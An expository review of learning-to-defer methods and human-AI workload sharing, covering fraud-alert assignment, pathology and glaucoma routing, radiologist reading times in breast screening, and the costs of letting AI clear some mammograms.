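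This constant is right only while the mix of cases and the shares stay the same. In the three-alert example, a fee of 4 defers B alone, as it should. With D in the batch, the same fee defers two alerts to one slot. If the analyst is off sick, it still defers B, and if a colleague joins her, it leaves C with the classifier and a slot worth 3 unused. For this reason, Alves and colleagues reject the constant fee per expert that Mao and colleagues proposed to control workload. DeCCaF takes the day's capacities as an input, so it doesn't need retraining when the roster changes. Wu and colleagues instead use an algorithm that keeps a running count of how far each agent is above its target share and raises that agent's fee as the count grows. This controls the average, but an agent can still get too many cases on a particular day.

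Tuning a fee to reach a chosen workload is also difficult in practice. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, found that it took many attempts and sometimes never worked. They also tried a penalty for missing a target coverage of 20%. With a penalty weight of 1, the classifier got no cases, and with a weight of 50 it got all of them. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*, report that small changes to a cost weight often sent coverage to 0% or 100%. One possible reason is that if an expert saves about the same amount on most cases, the system will defer nearly everything when the fee is just below that amount and almost nothing when it is just above.

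DeCCaF has to collect a batch of alerts before it can assign any, so some alerts wait. Any alert without a slot then gets an automatic decision. In the queue that Saketos and colleagues model, the system decides on each case immediately and only deferred cases wait.

### Results with simulated analysts

Alves and colleagues made six scenarios by combining the three cost ratios with two alert rates, setting the alert model to flag either 5% or 15% of legitimate applications. They ran each scenario 25 times with different training histories and capacities. The classifier and each analyst took about a tenth of the alerts, for a deferral rate of about 90%. A real classifier could handle any number of alerts, but the researchers limited its share to test how well the method distributes alerts among people.

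One baseline assigned alerts at random within the same limits. Another, adapted from earlier work, trained a separate model for each analyst and sent each alert to the analyst with the highest predicted chance of being right among those with capacity left. The table gives the cost of errors per hundred alerts, with a missed fraud counted as 1.

| Legitimate applications flagged | Cost of a false alarm | Classifier alone | Random | Best analyst with a free slot | DeCCaF |
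|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

The paper reports an average reduction of 8.4% in misclassification cost but doesn't say what it is compared with. Based on the table's rounded figures, the reduction is about 9% relative to the baseline that picks the best analyst with a free slot. DeCCaF was significantly better than that baseline in five scenarios. It was no better than random assignment in the table's top row.

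The gain over random assignment takes no extra analyst time, because both methods defer the same number of alerts. The gain over the classifier alone does take analyst time, and the table leaves out review fees. In the second row, about 90 reviews avoid errors that would cost as much as 1.18 missed frauds, so using the team is worthwhile only if a review costs less than about 1.3% of the cost of a missed fraud.

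Much of DeCCaF's improvement may come from planning the whole batch, although Alves and colleagues attribute it to modelling all the analysts together. Their joint model ranked analysts' right and wrong answers about as well as the separate models did, and its probabilities were less accurate when false alarms were most expensive. DeCCaF still had the lower cost in those scenarios. In the three-alert example, a method that takes alerts in order could give the only slot to A and save 2 instead of 6.

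The simulated analysts also make the task easier in some respects. A program generated each answer by taking the reference label and reversing it with a probability that depended on the application's details and the alert model's score. The researchers set the analysts' average error cost close to the classifier's, so the results do not show whether real analysts are that good. Each analyst's accuracy stayed the same however many alerts they had handled.

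Real analysts may object to such a system because banks routinely evaluate them on their performance, and if the system sends the hardest alerts to the best analyst, her measured accuracy falls. Alves and colleagues suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen alerts so that they can be compared fairly. These alerts would also supply new training data.

### Sharing images among pathologists

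Nguyen and colleagues tested workload limits on answers from real clinicians. In one dataset, three pathologists had classified images of colon tissue. Their accuracies were 91%, 87% and 99%, compared with 82% for the classifier. The researchers randomly deleted half of each pathologist's training answers to imitate a hospital where no pathologist reads every image. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the missing answers and retraining its models on those estimates.

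Each decision-maker has a lower and an upper limit on their share of the images. During training, the algorithm multiplies the probability of choosing each expert by a factor that is the same for every image. It lowers the factor for anyone above their upper limit, which is another way of penalising overuse.

When the classifier took about a quarter of the images and the pathologists' workloads had no limits, the most accurate pathologist got 46% of all images and the team was right on 97.42%. Giving the pathologists equal shares lowered accuracy to 96.35%, raising errors from about 2.6 to 3.7 per hundred images. Nguyen and colleagues consider the extra errors acceptable, partly because overworking the best pathologist could make her less accurate. On images of mouse bone with eight annotators, equal shares improved accuracy, because the annotators who did best on the training images did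 not always do best on the test images.

*Optimising Human–AI collaboration to reduce clinical workload and improve cancer diagnostic accuracy* (AlphaGalileo, March 2026), the University of Surrey's account of the work, highlights a test with 70% of the answers missing. With the two less accurate pathologists, accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage was 88.4% in that test, compared with 89.5% with complete answers. The pathologists had classified the images long before the experiment, so it could not show how workload would affect them.

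Unlike DeCCaF, this method can assign each image as it arrives. However, its workload limits hold only on average, and because they are part of the training, a new roster requires retraining.

### A router for glaucoma screening

Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and doctors look for signs of it in photographs of the retina. *MPD2-Router* (Zhan, 2026) describes a system that decides whether to defer a photograph and, if so, to which of up to 12 readers. A missed glaucoma costs 2.0, a false alarm costs 1.5 and each reader has a fee. The system also has a target deferral rate, penalties for relying too much on a few readers, and a list of who is available for each photograph. A reader counts as available if the dataset contains their answer for that photograph, so the list does not represent a staff roster.

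On 899 test photographs, the classifier alone was right on 75.5%, with an average error cost of 0.372. The router deferred 43.7% of the photographs to readers, which raised accuracy to 96.0% and reduced the error cost to 0.068. Readers' fees added 0.113, for a total cost of 0.181. An adapted version of Narasimhan and colleagues' post-hoc method had a total cost of 0.187, with more errors but lower fees. If fees were about 18% higher, the two methods would have the same total cost.

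Zhan also varied the target deferral rate. The results show that each extra deferral saves less as the capacity limit loosens. When the actual rate rose from 20% to 34%, the error cost fell from 0.162 to 0.098, a saving of about 0.45 per extra deferral. From 34% to 48%, each extra deferral saved only about 0.05. Deferrals in the main comparison cost an average of about 0.26 each in fees, so at those fees the deferrals beyond 34% were probably not worth it.

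Removing the penalties for relying on a few readers raised the busiest reader's share of the deferred work from 37% to 49% but left the error cost at 0.091, so spreading the work did little harm.

Most of the readers' answers are artificial, though. Only the Indian dataset, with 336 of the test photographs, has real diagnoses from five ophthalmologists. For a Chinese dataset, Zhan generated answers from the reference labels and seven experts' outlines of the optic nerve head. For a Singaporean dataset, Zhan copied answers from similar photographs with the same reference label. On the photographs with real diagnoses, the router's total cost was 0.188, against 0.175 for the version of Narasimhan and colleagues' method. The router's errors cost less, but its extra spending on readers exceeded that saving.

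## How long radiologists take in breast screening

The review fees in the examples so far were not based on timing people at work. Norway's breast screening programme has such timings for more than 400,000 reads, because its software logs when a radiologist opens a case and enters a result. British researchers have combined similar timings with case counts to estimate how much time an AI reader would save. In both countries, the estimate depends heavily on a small share of cases that take much longer than the rest.

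### Double reading, arbitration and recall

In most European programmes, two clinicians read each woman's mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breasts. Most are radiologists, although in the UK specially trained radiographers also read mammograms. This double reading finds cancers that a single reader would miss. If the two readers disagree, the case goes to arbitration, in which one or more readers review it again and reach a single decision. If they decide the images look suspicious, the programme recalls the woman for more images, an ultrasound scan or a biopsy.

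Norway invites women aged 50 to 69 to screening every two years. Two readers each score each breast from 1 (no sign of cancer) to 5 (high suspicion), and a score of 2 or more from either reader sends the case to a consensus meeting, the Norwegian form of arbitration. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) reports that, of the women screened in 2024, 7.2% had a consensus meeting, 3.2% were recalled and 0.63% were found to have cancer.

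The UK invites women for breast screening every three years. Its local services have different rules for arbitration, and Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied five of them in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. Three services arbitrated only cases where the two readers disagreed, which were between 2.7% and 3.9% of women. The other two arbitrated every case that either reader proposed to recall, which were 5.6% and 12.1% of women.

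An AI system can replace the second reader. If the AI and the first reader both clear a woman, nobody else looks at her images. If they disagree, people arbitrate, so their disagreement functions as a rejector.

### Timing a read

Hovda and colleagues measured the time between a radiologist activating a woman's record and entering the score. Aase, Holen and colleagues (2018) had used the same measure in Bergen, Norway, in *A randomized controlled trial of digital breast tomosynthesis versus digital mammography*. Such logs are easy to collect and cover every case, but they also include time the radiologist spends on the phone or out of the room.

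The 441,276 reads in the national data ranged from 0 seconds to 4 hours and 47 minutes, with a mean of 48 seconds and a median of 25. Hovda and colleagues assumed that a radiologist who took more than ten minutes had been interrupted or had forgotten to log out, so they excluded those 2,792 reads (0.6% of the total). Excluding them lowered the mean to 41 seconds and left the median at 25. The excluded reads must have averaged roughly 19 minutes and made up about 15% of the recorded time.

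Some of that time was probably real work. A ten-minute cut-off does not distinguish a break from eleven minutes spent comparing old images. Reading times also omit some of the work on difficult cases. At some Norwegian centres, a radiologist who wants to see more old images or discuss a case gives it a score of 2, which moves the work to the consensus meeting.

The mean is much higher than the median because most reads are quick and a few are slow. For example, nine reads of 25 seconds and one of 185 seconds have a median of 25 seconds and a mean of 41. The median describes a typical read, but the total reading time is the mean multiplied by the number of reads. For the 438,484 reads left after the exclusion, the mean gives a total of about 5,000 hours, while the median would give about 3,000. A review fee is an expected cost, so it should also be based on a mean, preferably the mean for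 similar cases.

The Bergen data suggest that such a mean is hard to improve with simple facts about the woman. Reads took 43 seconds on average if she had been screened before and 33 seconds if she had not, probably because earlier images take time to compare. Across four grades of breast density, the mean ranged only from 39 to 44 seconds. The type of image made more difference. Aase and colleagues compared ordinary mammograms with tomosynthesis, which combines several X-rays from different angles into a stack of thin slices, and found that a tomosynthesis read took 71 seconds on average and an ordinary one 41.

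A person with a stopwatch can exclude interruptions and time meetings that no software records. But this takes an observer's time, and people may work differently when watched. Aase and colleagues used stopwatches only to measure how long women spent in the examination room, over about 970 visits.

When nobody has measured how long a task takes, researchers rely on schedules and on asking staff. Hovda and colleagues used appointment schedules at Norwegian centres for their figure of one hour of a radiologist's time per recalled woman. They also asked several radiologists, who agreed that one minute per read was reasonable. An older European guideline recommends a similar pace of 60 examinations an hour.

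### What one reader fewer saves in Norway

Hovda and colleagues used these times to estimate how much work Norway would save if AI replaced one of the two readers for every woman. They rounded the times up because some of the work happens outside the logged intervals. They also counted a person-year as 180 days of seven hours to allow for meetings, teaching and illness.

| Task | Share of screened women | Evidence on time | Time in the estimate | Person-years in 2024 |
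|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two reads | 100% | Mean of 41 seconds per read | 1 minute × 2 radiologists | 6.5 |
| Consensus | 7.2% | Mean of 2 minutes 12 seconds per meeting | 5 minutes × 2.5 radiologists | 2.9 |
| Recall | 3.2% | One hour in the schedule | 60 minutes × 1 radiologist | 6.3 |

Replacing one reader would halve the figure in the first row and save about 3.3 person-years. The country's breast centres have 70.7 full-time radiologist positions in total, so this is less than 5% of their radiologists' work. Most of the radiologists' time goes to other tasks, such as examining women with symptoms. The gain would vary by centre, since reading takes 5% to 21% of the available time.

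The AI saves one minute per screened woman and each recall takes sixty, so recalling one more woman in every sixty screened would cancel the saving. That is a modest rise, to a recall rate of about 4.9%. Hovda and colleagues calculated that at a rate of 5.5%, recalls would take 10.8 person-years, 4.5 more than in 2024. Norway would then need about 1.2 more person-years with the AI than without it.

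Rounding up the reading time makes the AI look more useful, because reading is the only task it takes over. With the measured mean of 41 seconds, replacing a reader saves about 2.2 person-years, and a recall rate of 4.3% is enough to cancel that saving. The estimate of one hour for a recall appointment, which nobody timed, matters just as much. If an appointment took half an hour of a radiologist's time, the recall rate could rise twice as far before the saving disappeared.

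More consensus meetings would also use up some of the saving. In one of Hovda and colleagues' scenarios, 10% of women go to consensus and 3.6% are recalled. The additional work takes 1.9 person-years, which leaves 1.3 of the 3.3 person-years saved. This doesn't account for licence fees or staff time for testing and maintaining the software.

A rise to 5.5% is a pessimistic scenario. Hovda and colleagues note that in prospective studies, AI-supported reading has left recall rates unchanged or raised them only slightly. Some additional recalls find cancers, a benefit that an estimate of staff time leaves out.

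### Fewer reads and more arbitrations in the UK

Kelly and colleagues tested a Google AI system on mammograms from 2015 and 2016 and calculated what would have happened if it had replaced the second reader. The number of human reads before arbitration would have fallen by 46.4%, from 249,916 to 133,943. The reduction was less than half because the AI could not process the images of about 9,000 women, who would still have needed two human readers. Arbitrations would have risen by 60.3%, from 7,740 to 12,408, because the AI disagreed with the first reader more often than the second reader had.

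If an arbitration takes as long as a first-stage read, the total falls from 257,656 reads to 146,351, a saving of 43%. Kelly and colleagues assumed that an arbitration takes as long as five reads, in which case the total falls from 288,616 to 195,983, a saving of 32%. Assuming that all reviews take the same time therefore overstates the saving by 11 percentage points, because the AI removes short reviews and adds long ones.

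If an arbitration takes as long as k reads, the AI saves the time of 115,973 − 4,668k reads. This is positive for k below about 25, so the AI almost certainly saves some time at these services. The amount of time saved is less certain, and so is whose time it is. Some services let radiographers do first-stage reads but not arbitrations, so the AI could save radiographers' time there while taking up more of the radiologists' time.

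A companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), had 22 clinical readers, working in pairs, settle 8,732 arbitrations from a sample of 45,602 women at two London centres. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, using the AI raised arbitrations from 891 to 2,158 (142%). At the centre that already arbitrated every proposed recall, they rose from 2,558 to 3,125 (22%).

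Warren and colleagues also counted an arbitration as five reads and reported that reading time fell by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second. These percentages compare the net saving with first-stage reads alone. If the baseline also includes the arbitrations the centres needed before they used AI, the reductions are 33% and 34%. The second centre's figure drops more because its baseline contained far more arbitration work.

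Most of the added arbitration was for false alarms. The pairs correctly overruled the AI 2,307 times when it had flagged a woman without cancer. They also overruled it for 93 women who had cancer or later developed it, and 80 of these cancers had gone undetected at the original screening. After arbitration, the share of cancers found was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% with two human readers, a difference that could be due to chance. Both shares are low because the total includes cancers that appeared up to 39 months later.

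The number of arbitrations also depends on the AI's threshold for flagging a case, which may not carry over from old images to new ones. Kelly and colleagues ran the system at two services in late 2023 and early 2024, without letting it affect anyone's care. It initially flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After the researchers adjusted the threshold, the AI's rates were 6.7% and 10%, still above the first readers' 4.7% at both services. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) similarly warns that simulations on past data may underestimate the arbitration burden, which depends on how often AI and humans disagree in practice.

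The background trial also measured delay, which is part of the review fee. The AI's result was ready a median of 17.7 minutes after screening, and the first human read a median of 2.08 days after. Nearly all of that gap is queueing time, since the read itself takes less than a minute.

### Where the factor of five comes from

Kelly and colleagues based their factor on averages of 132 seconds for an arbitration and 25 seconds for a single read. They cite Khoo, Taylor and Given-Wilson's 2005 study of computer-aided detection in British screening for both figures. The same two numbers occur in the Norwegian data. Consensus meetings in Bergen took a mean of 2 minutes 12 seconds (132 seconds), and the median read took 25 seconds in the national data and 26 seconds in Bergen.

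The match may be a coincidence, but dividing a mean by a median would overstate the relative time arbitration takes. In Bergen, the ratio of the means is 132 to 41, or 3.2, and that of the medians is 115 to 26, or 4.4. The ratio of means is the right one for estimating total workload.

Counting every radiologist in the meeting, by contrast, raises the factor. Aase and colleagues timed each meeting once, however many radiologists attended, and the Norwegian rules require at least two. Two radiologists who spend 132 seconds on a case use 264 seconds of working time, or 6.4 average reads. The factor of five seems to include only one radiologist's time, since 132 divided by 25 is already 5.3. The total of 7,740 arbitrations also probably counts each arbitration only once, since the five services' arbitration rates imply about 6,400 arbitrated women among those whose images the AI could process.

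The table applies different factors to the case counts of Kelly and colleagues.

| Assumed cost of an arbitration | In single reads | Total without AI | Total with AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a first-stage read | 1 | 257,656 | 146,351 | 43% |
| Bergen means, one person's time | 3.2 | 274,684 | 173,649 | 37% |
| Kelly and colleagues | 5 | 288,616 | 195,983 | 32% |
| Bergen means, two people | 6.4 | 299,452 | 213,354 | 29% |
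| Bergen means, three people | 9.7 | 324,994 | 254,301 | 22% |

The two problems partly offset each other, so a factor of five is reasonable, though perhaps slightly low, for a service where two people arbitrate. It is probably too high where a single senior reader decides. At the screening centre in Aberdeen, a third reader settles disagreements alone, and an arbitration takes 60 to 120 seconds on average, compared with 30 to 60 for an ordinary read. Using that factor of about two would raise the saving to 40%.

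### Extra reviews in Aberdeen

The Aberdeen figures come from the GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026). It covered 10,889 women, all of whom had the usual double reading. If the AI flagged a woman whom the human readers had cleared, two or three senior readers reviewed her images with the areas flagged by the AI marked. This happened for 1,345 women, about one in eight. A member of the research team timed each review with a stopwatch.

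| Length of review | Reviews | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 7 (0.8%) | 3 |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 357 | 19 (5.3%) | 4 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 114 | 19 (16.7%) | 2 |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 16 | 5 (31.3%) | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | 5 (50%) | 0 |

The average review lasted about 32 seconds, calculated from the middle of each time band, which is much less than an ordinary arbitration at the same centre. Most of the AI's flags were easy to dismiss. In 54% of the cases that the readers dismissed, earlier mammograms, which the AI did not have, showed that the suspicious area had not changed. In another 30%, the marked area looked clearly benign.

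Longer reviews were much more likely to end in a recall. Reviews of more than a minute made up a tenth of the total but produced nearly half of the recalls with a recorded time. A rejector that uses the same deferral cost for all 1,345 reviews would therefore set it too high for the many quick dismissals and too low for the cases most likely to need action.

De Vries and colleagues also estimated the total workload under their main plan. The AI replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first that a woman doesn't need to return, and senior readers still check the AI's additional flags. The number of human reads would fall by 31% if one senior reader checks each of these flags, by 25% if two do and by 19% if three do.

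These percentages count every look at a case as one read, however long it takes. In the UK-wide figures above, this overstated the AI's saving because the added reviews were slow. In Aberdeen it probably understates the saving, because most of the added reviews took less time than an ordinary read. The correct adjustment depends on why the case came back for review. A disagreement between a human reader and the AI may need discussion, but a flag on an old, unchanged spot usually does not.

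The savings apply only to women whose images the AI can read. In Aberdeen, the AI excluded about one examination in ten, so the savings across a whole service would be smaller.

### How the AI's output changes reading time

Reading times also change when radiologists can see what the AI concluded. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) reports times from German screening centres where software tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal. Radiologists spent a mean of 39 seconds on these and 67 seconds on the others. Leaving all the normal-tagged examinations to the AI would therefore remove 57% of the reads but only about 43% of the reading time. Radiologists took longest when the software warned them that they were about to clear a suspicious examination, with a median of 99 seconds, compared with 16 for normal-tagged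 examinations.

These differences arise partly because examinations tagged as normal are easier on average, but radiologists may also read them faster because of the tag. The German data cannot separate the two effects because the researchers had no reading times from the group that worked without AI.

Goh, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, asked 17 radiologists in Singapore to read 500 mammograms with and without AI while an assistant recorded the time, including the time to fill in a form. AI cut the most senior radiologists' average time from 73 to 58 seconds for women without cancer, but only from 88 to 83 seconds for women with cancer. This widened the gap between easy and difficult cases, which makes a constant review fee less accurate. Part of the speed-up may be practice, since everyone read the images first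 without AI and then again with AI after a month's break. Half of the women had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in Norwegian screening, so the averages would not apply to routine work.

Reads can also take longer when the AI is wrong. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) reports an online experiment in which 92 radiologists each assessed 15 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a real AI. The researchers had written the suggestions and made about a quarter of them wrong. Radiologists took an average of 79 seconds per mammogram, but 89 seconds when they looked at a wrong suggestion and still gave the right answer, and 113 seconds when they followed a suggestion that overstated the danger.

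These measurements don't isolate the delay that a wrong suggestion causes, because the researchers grouped the reads by what the radiologist decided. A difficult image could both slow a radiologist down and make her more likely to follow bad advice. More than half of the participants read fewer than ten mammograms a week, so their times are also a poor guide to those of screening specialists, who read thousands a year.

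Radiologists did not always read more slowly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. When they followed a suggestion that understated the danger, they took 75 seconds, slightly less than average. If this also happens in screening, a hospital could not use reading times to spot the AI errors most likely to leave a cancer undetected.

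## Which mammograms to leave to the AI, and at what price

When AI replaces only the second reader, at least one person still looks at every woman's mammograms. A rejector can instead leave some women's images entirely to the AI. Researchers have used mammograms from past screening rounds to test several rules for choosing these women. Economists have estimated how much such arrangements would save, and their estimates depend heavily on the costs they assign to a radiologist's read and to a missed cancer.

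### Learning which scores to defer

CoDoC is an early rejector of this kind, developed mainly at Google and DeepMind and published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) designed it for hospitals that buy a diagnostic AI and are not allowed to alter it. CoDoC therefore uses only the score that the AI gives each case. It learns from past cases for which the hospital has this score, the clinicians' decision and the eventual diagnosis.

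A woman whose score is below the AI's threshold would go home if the AI decided. Deferring her case helps if she has cancer and the clinicians catch it, and does harm if she is healthy and they recall her. CoDoC defers a narrow band of scores below the threshold when

λ × (share of all cancers that are in the band and that clinicians catch) > (1 − λ) × (share of all healthy women who are in the band and whom clinicians recall)

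Above the threshold, deferring to clinicians prevents false alarms for the healthy women they clear, but any cancers they miss go undetected. The weight λ sets how much each kind of error counts relative to the other. The UK test data had about 61 healthy women for each woman with cancer, so a λ of one half makes one missed cancer as bad as 61 false alarms.

Suppose λ is one half and a band of scores just below the threshold contains 2% of all cancers and 3% of all healthy women. If clinicians catch half of these cancers and recall a tenth of these healthy women, the system compares, before weighting, 1% of all cancers caught with 0.3% of all healthy women recalled, so it defers. A band of very low scores might contain 0.2% of all cancers and 20% of all healthy women. If clinicians catch half of these cancers and recall 3% of these healthy women, the comparison is 0.1% with 0.6%, so the system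 leaves the band to the AI.

Cancers are rare, so many different score ranges can do equally well on the training cases. CoDoC therefore smooths the distributions of scores before comparing them. On the large UK dataset, a plain search for the best thresholds worked almost as well, but smoothing helped at an American hospital with only 26 cancers in the training data.

The UK test covered 25,856 women, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. Sensitivity is the share of these cancers that an arrangement detects, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it clears.

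| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human reads per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
| CoDoC, deferring to one reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

Dvijotham and colleagues report that CoDoC with double reading produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading alone and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. The specificities in the table imply about 20% fewer false positives.

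The researchers also describe the version that defers to one reader as more accurate than double reading, but its sensitivity was about three percentage points lower. Deferring to double reading instead would take about 14,000 more reads, catch about 16 more cancers and avoid about 100 false alarms. That is nearly 900 extra reads for each additional cancer. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the price of a read, which CoDoC's basic rule doesn't include. The researchers note that a user can add a penalty for deferral, and they leave the economics to later work.

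A rule that defers cases based on the AI's score cannot always improve on the AI. In a test on chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC reduced false positives for three commercial AI systems but not for the two most accurate ones. To find out why, the researchers let the rule defer up to ten separate score ranges and fitted it directly to the test cases. Even with this unfair advantage, it barely improved on those two systems. A clinic could run the same check on its own past cases before paying anyone to review deferred ones.

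### Letting the AI decide only when it is certain

Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands added a separate measure of the AI's uncertainty. Their study appeared in August 2025 in a journal of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), whose account, *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation*, calls the method hybrid reading. If the AI is certain, it clears or recalls the woman itself. Otherwise, two radiologists read her mammograms as usual.

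The best-performing measure was the entropy of the probability that the most suspicious region is malignant. For a yes/no question, entropy is highest, at 1, when the probability is 0.5, and falls to about 0.14 when the probability is 0.02 or 0.98. The AI therefore keeps the examinations whose most suspicious region has a probability of malignancy near 0 or 1, much as under Chow's rule.

The researchers used about 41,500 Dutch examinations from 2003 to 2018. They set the thresholds on one half and tested them on the other. The AI decided 38.1% of the examinations. The system detected 6.6 cancers per thousand examinations, compared with 6.7 for double reading, and recalled 23.6 women per thousand, compared with 23.9.

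Simpler rules did worse on the same data. According to *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, the AI alone had to recall 52.8 women per thousand to find as many cancers as double reading. Another rule let the AI clear the women with the lowest scores and sent everyone else to radiologists, but it had to defer 91.1% of examinations to keep detection and recall unchanged.

Radiologists probably also make more mistakes where the AI is unsure. Double reading found 88.9% of the cancers in examinations where the AI was certain. The overall detection rate and the number of cancers in each group imply that it found only about 64% of the others. However, this estimate depends heavily on the detection rate used. The dataset contains 332 screen-detected cancers, which would be 8.0 per thousand examinations, and at that rate the difference disappears. The two rates may differ because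 some of the 332 cancers were detected only at a later screening round.

If the 64% estimate is right, most of the cancers that hybrid reading misses are in deferred examinations, where radiologists overlook them. Deferring these examinations still makes sense, because the AI was less sensitive on them than the radiologists were at the same specificity.

Under this rule, the AI makes 19% of the recall decisions without a radiologist, and Verboom notes that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. AJMC's *AI Assisted Mammography Practical Applications* reports that the researchers also suggest a version in which the AI decides alone only when it is certain that the risk is low. The AI recalls about 4.5 women per thousand on its own, so sending them to radiologists would add very little work, raising the share of deferred examinations from 61.9% to about 62.3%.

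### Dismissal with a limit on missed cancers

Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, let the AI only dismiss examinations, never recall anyone. Their rule has to keep a set share of cancers, either 98% or 95%, in the radiologists' queue. (Machine-learning researchers call this share "recall", which has nothing to do with calling a woman back.)

Their training loss includes a penalty for any image with cancer whose score p is too close to the dismissal threshold τ:

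max(0, τ + 0.10 − p)

With a threshold of 0.20, a cancer image that scores 0.25 gets a penalty of 0.05, and one that scores 0.35 gets none. The method recalculates the threshold before each pass through the training data because the scores shift as the model learns. On Canadian data, it dismissed 19.7% of examinations at the 98% target, versus 15.5% with a fixed training threshold. On a mixed American and Australian dataset, the figures were 14.3% and 9.9%. There, the method was slightly worse than the alternatives at ranking women by risk but still dismissed the most examinations, so a general accuracy score is a poor guide to how many an AI can safely dismiss.

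After training, the researchers set the final threshold on a fifth of the cases and tested it on the rest. In the Canadian data, that fifth contained only about 30 cancers, so meeting a 98% target meant keeping all of them. The threshold therefore depended on the one cancer with the lowest score.

They also calculated an upper limit, with 99% confidence, on the share of dismissed women who have cancer, which was 0.70% for the Canadian data. Only one of about 947 dismissed examinations had cancer, or roughly 0.1%, but the limit is much higher because the sample is small. The overall cancer rate in Norwegian screening is 0.63%, so a limit of 0.70% would not show that dismissed women there had a lower risk than screened women overall. The test set contained a higher share of cancers than ordinary screening does, which makes this a severe test, but a programme would still need far more data for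 a useful guarantee.

A commercial system seems able to dismiss many more examinations. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* reports that the 70% of Norwegian examinations with the lowest AI scores contained 107 (1.8%) of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, or about one in every 6,700 dismissed examinations. The same group contained 34.5% of the interval cancers, which appeared between screening rounds. Screening would have missed most of these with or without the AI, so counting them as errors of dismissal would exaggerate the harm of dismissal.

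### Examinations saved and minutes saved

None of the three deferral studies measured reading time. Dvijotham and colleagues counted reads, while the other two groups counted examinations that no radiologist would have to interpret. Using these counts to measure workload means assuming that deferred cases take an average amount of time to read.

The table uses a reading time of 39 seconds for each case the AI keeps and 67 seconds for each case it defers. These are the mean times at the German screening centres for examinations tagged normal and for the others. For CoDoC, the assumed deferral rate is one woman in three, since reads fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman.

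| Rule | Unit of workload | Reduction in that unit | Reduction in reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoDoC | Reads | 66% | 54% |
| Hybrid reading | Examinations | 38% | 26% |
| TRUST, Canadian data | Examinations | 20% | 13% |

These times are only a rough guide because the tags may have affected them. The differences between the rules also reflect different AI systems and different women.

Shafie and colleagues price their reduction at Ontario's fee of about CAD$31 for interpreting a mammogram. Dismissing 197 of every thousand examinations would save about CAD$6,100. The fee is the same for every examination, so the payer saves all of it even when the dismissed examination would have taken a few seconds to read. Radiologists would keep the slower examinations at the same fee, so their pay per minute would fall.

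### What a missed cancer costs in court

*Economics of AI and human task sharing for decision making in screening mammography* (Ahsen, Ayvaci and colleagues, 2025) compares the costs of three strategies for an American healthcare organisation. In the first, radiologists read every mammogram. In the second, the AI decides every case. In the third, which the researchers call delegation, the AI clears low-risk women and defers the rest to a radiologist.

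| Strategy | AI fee | Radiologist's fee | Follow-up | Litigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | None | Every woman | Each woman they recall | Each cancer they miss |
| Delegation | Every woman | Each deferred woman | Each deferred woman they recall | Each cancer that the AI clears or the radiologist misses |
| Automation | Every woman | None | Each woman the AI recalls | Each cancer the AI clears |

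The radiologist's fee is $167 per woman. Follow-up costs between about $1,224 and $2,612, and litigation costs either $756,156 or $1,157,866 per missed cancer. About 1.27 women per thousand have cancer. Radiologists find 85.6% of the cancers and recall 9.5% of healthy women. If follow-up costs $1,918, the midpoint, and litigation costs the lower figure, having radiologists read every mammogram costs $489 per woman, made up of $167 in fees, $184 in follow-up and $138 in litigation. The researchers' simulation gives $498.

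These figures also imply a threshold for delegation. If a woman's chance of cancer is p, the average cost of clearing her is p × $756,156. The average cost of deferring her is $167 for the radiologist, plus about $182 for the chance of an unnecessary recall and 0.144 × p × $756,156 for the chance that the radiologist misses a cancer. The two costs are equal when p is about 1 in 1,850, so the AI should clear women at lower risk than that. This assumes, as the model does, that radiologists are equally accurate at every AI score. If they find only 64% of cancers in women near the threshold, deferral is worth less, and the threshold rises to about 1 in 1,400.

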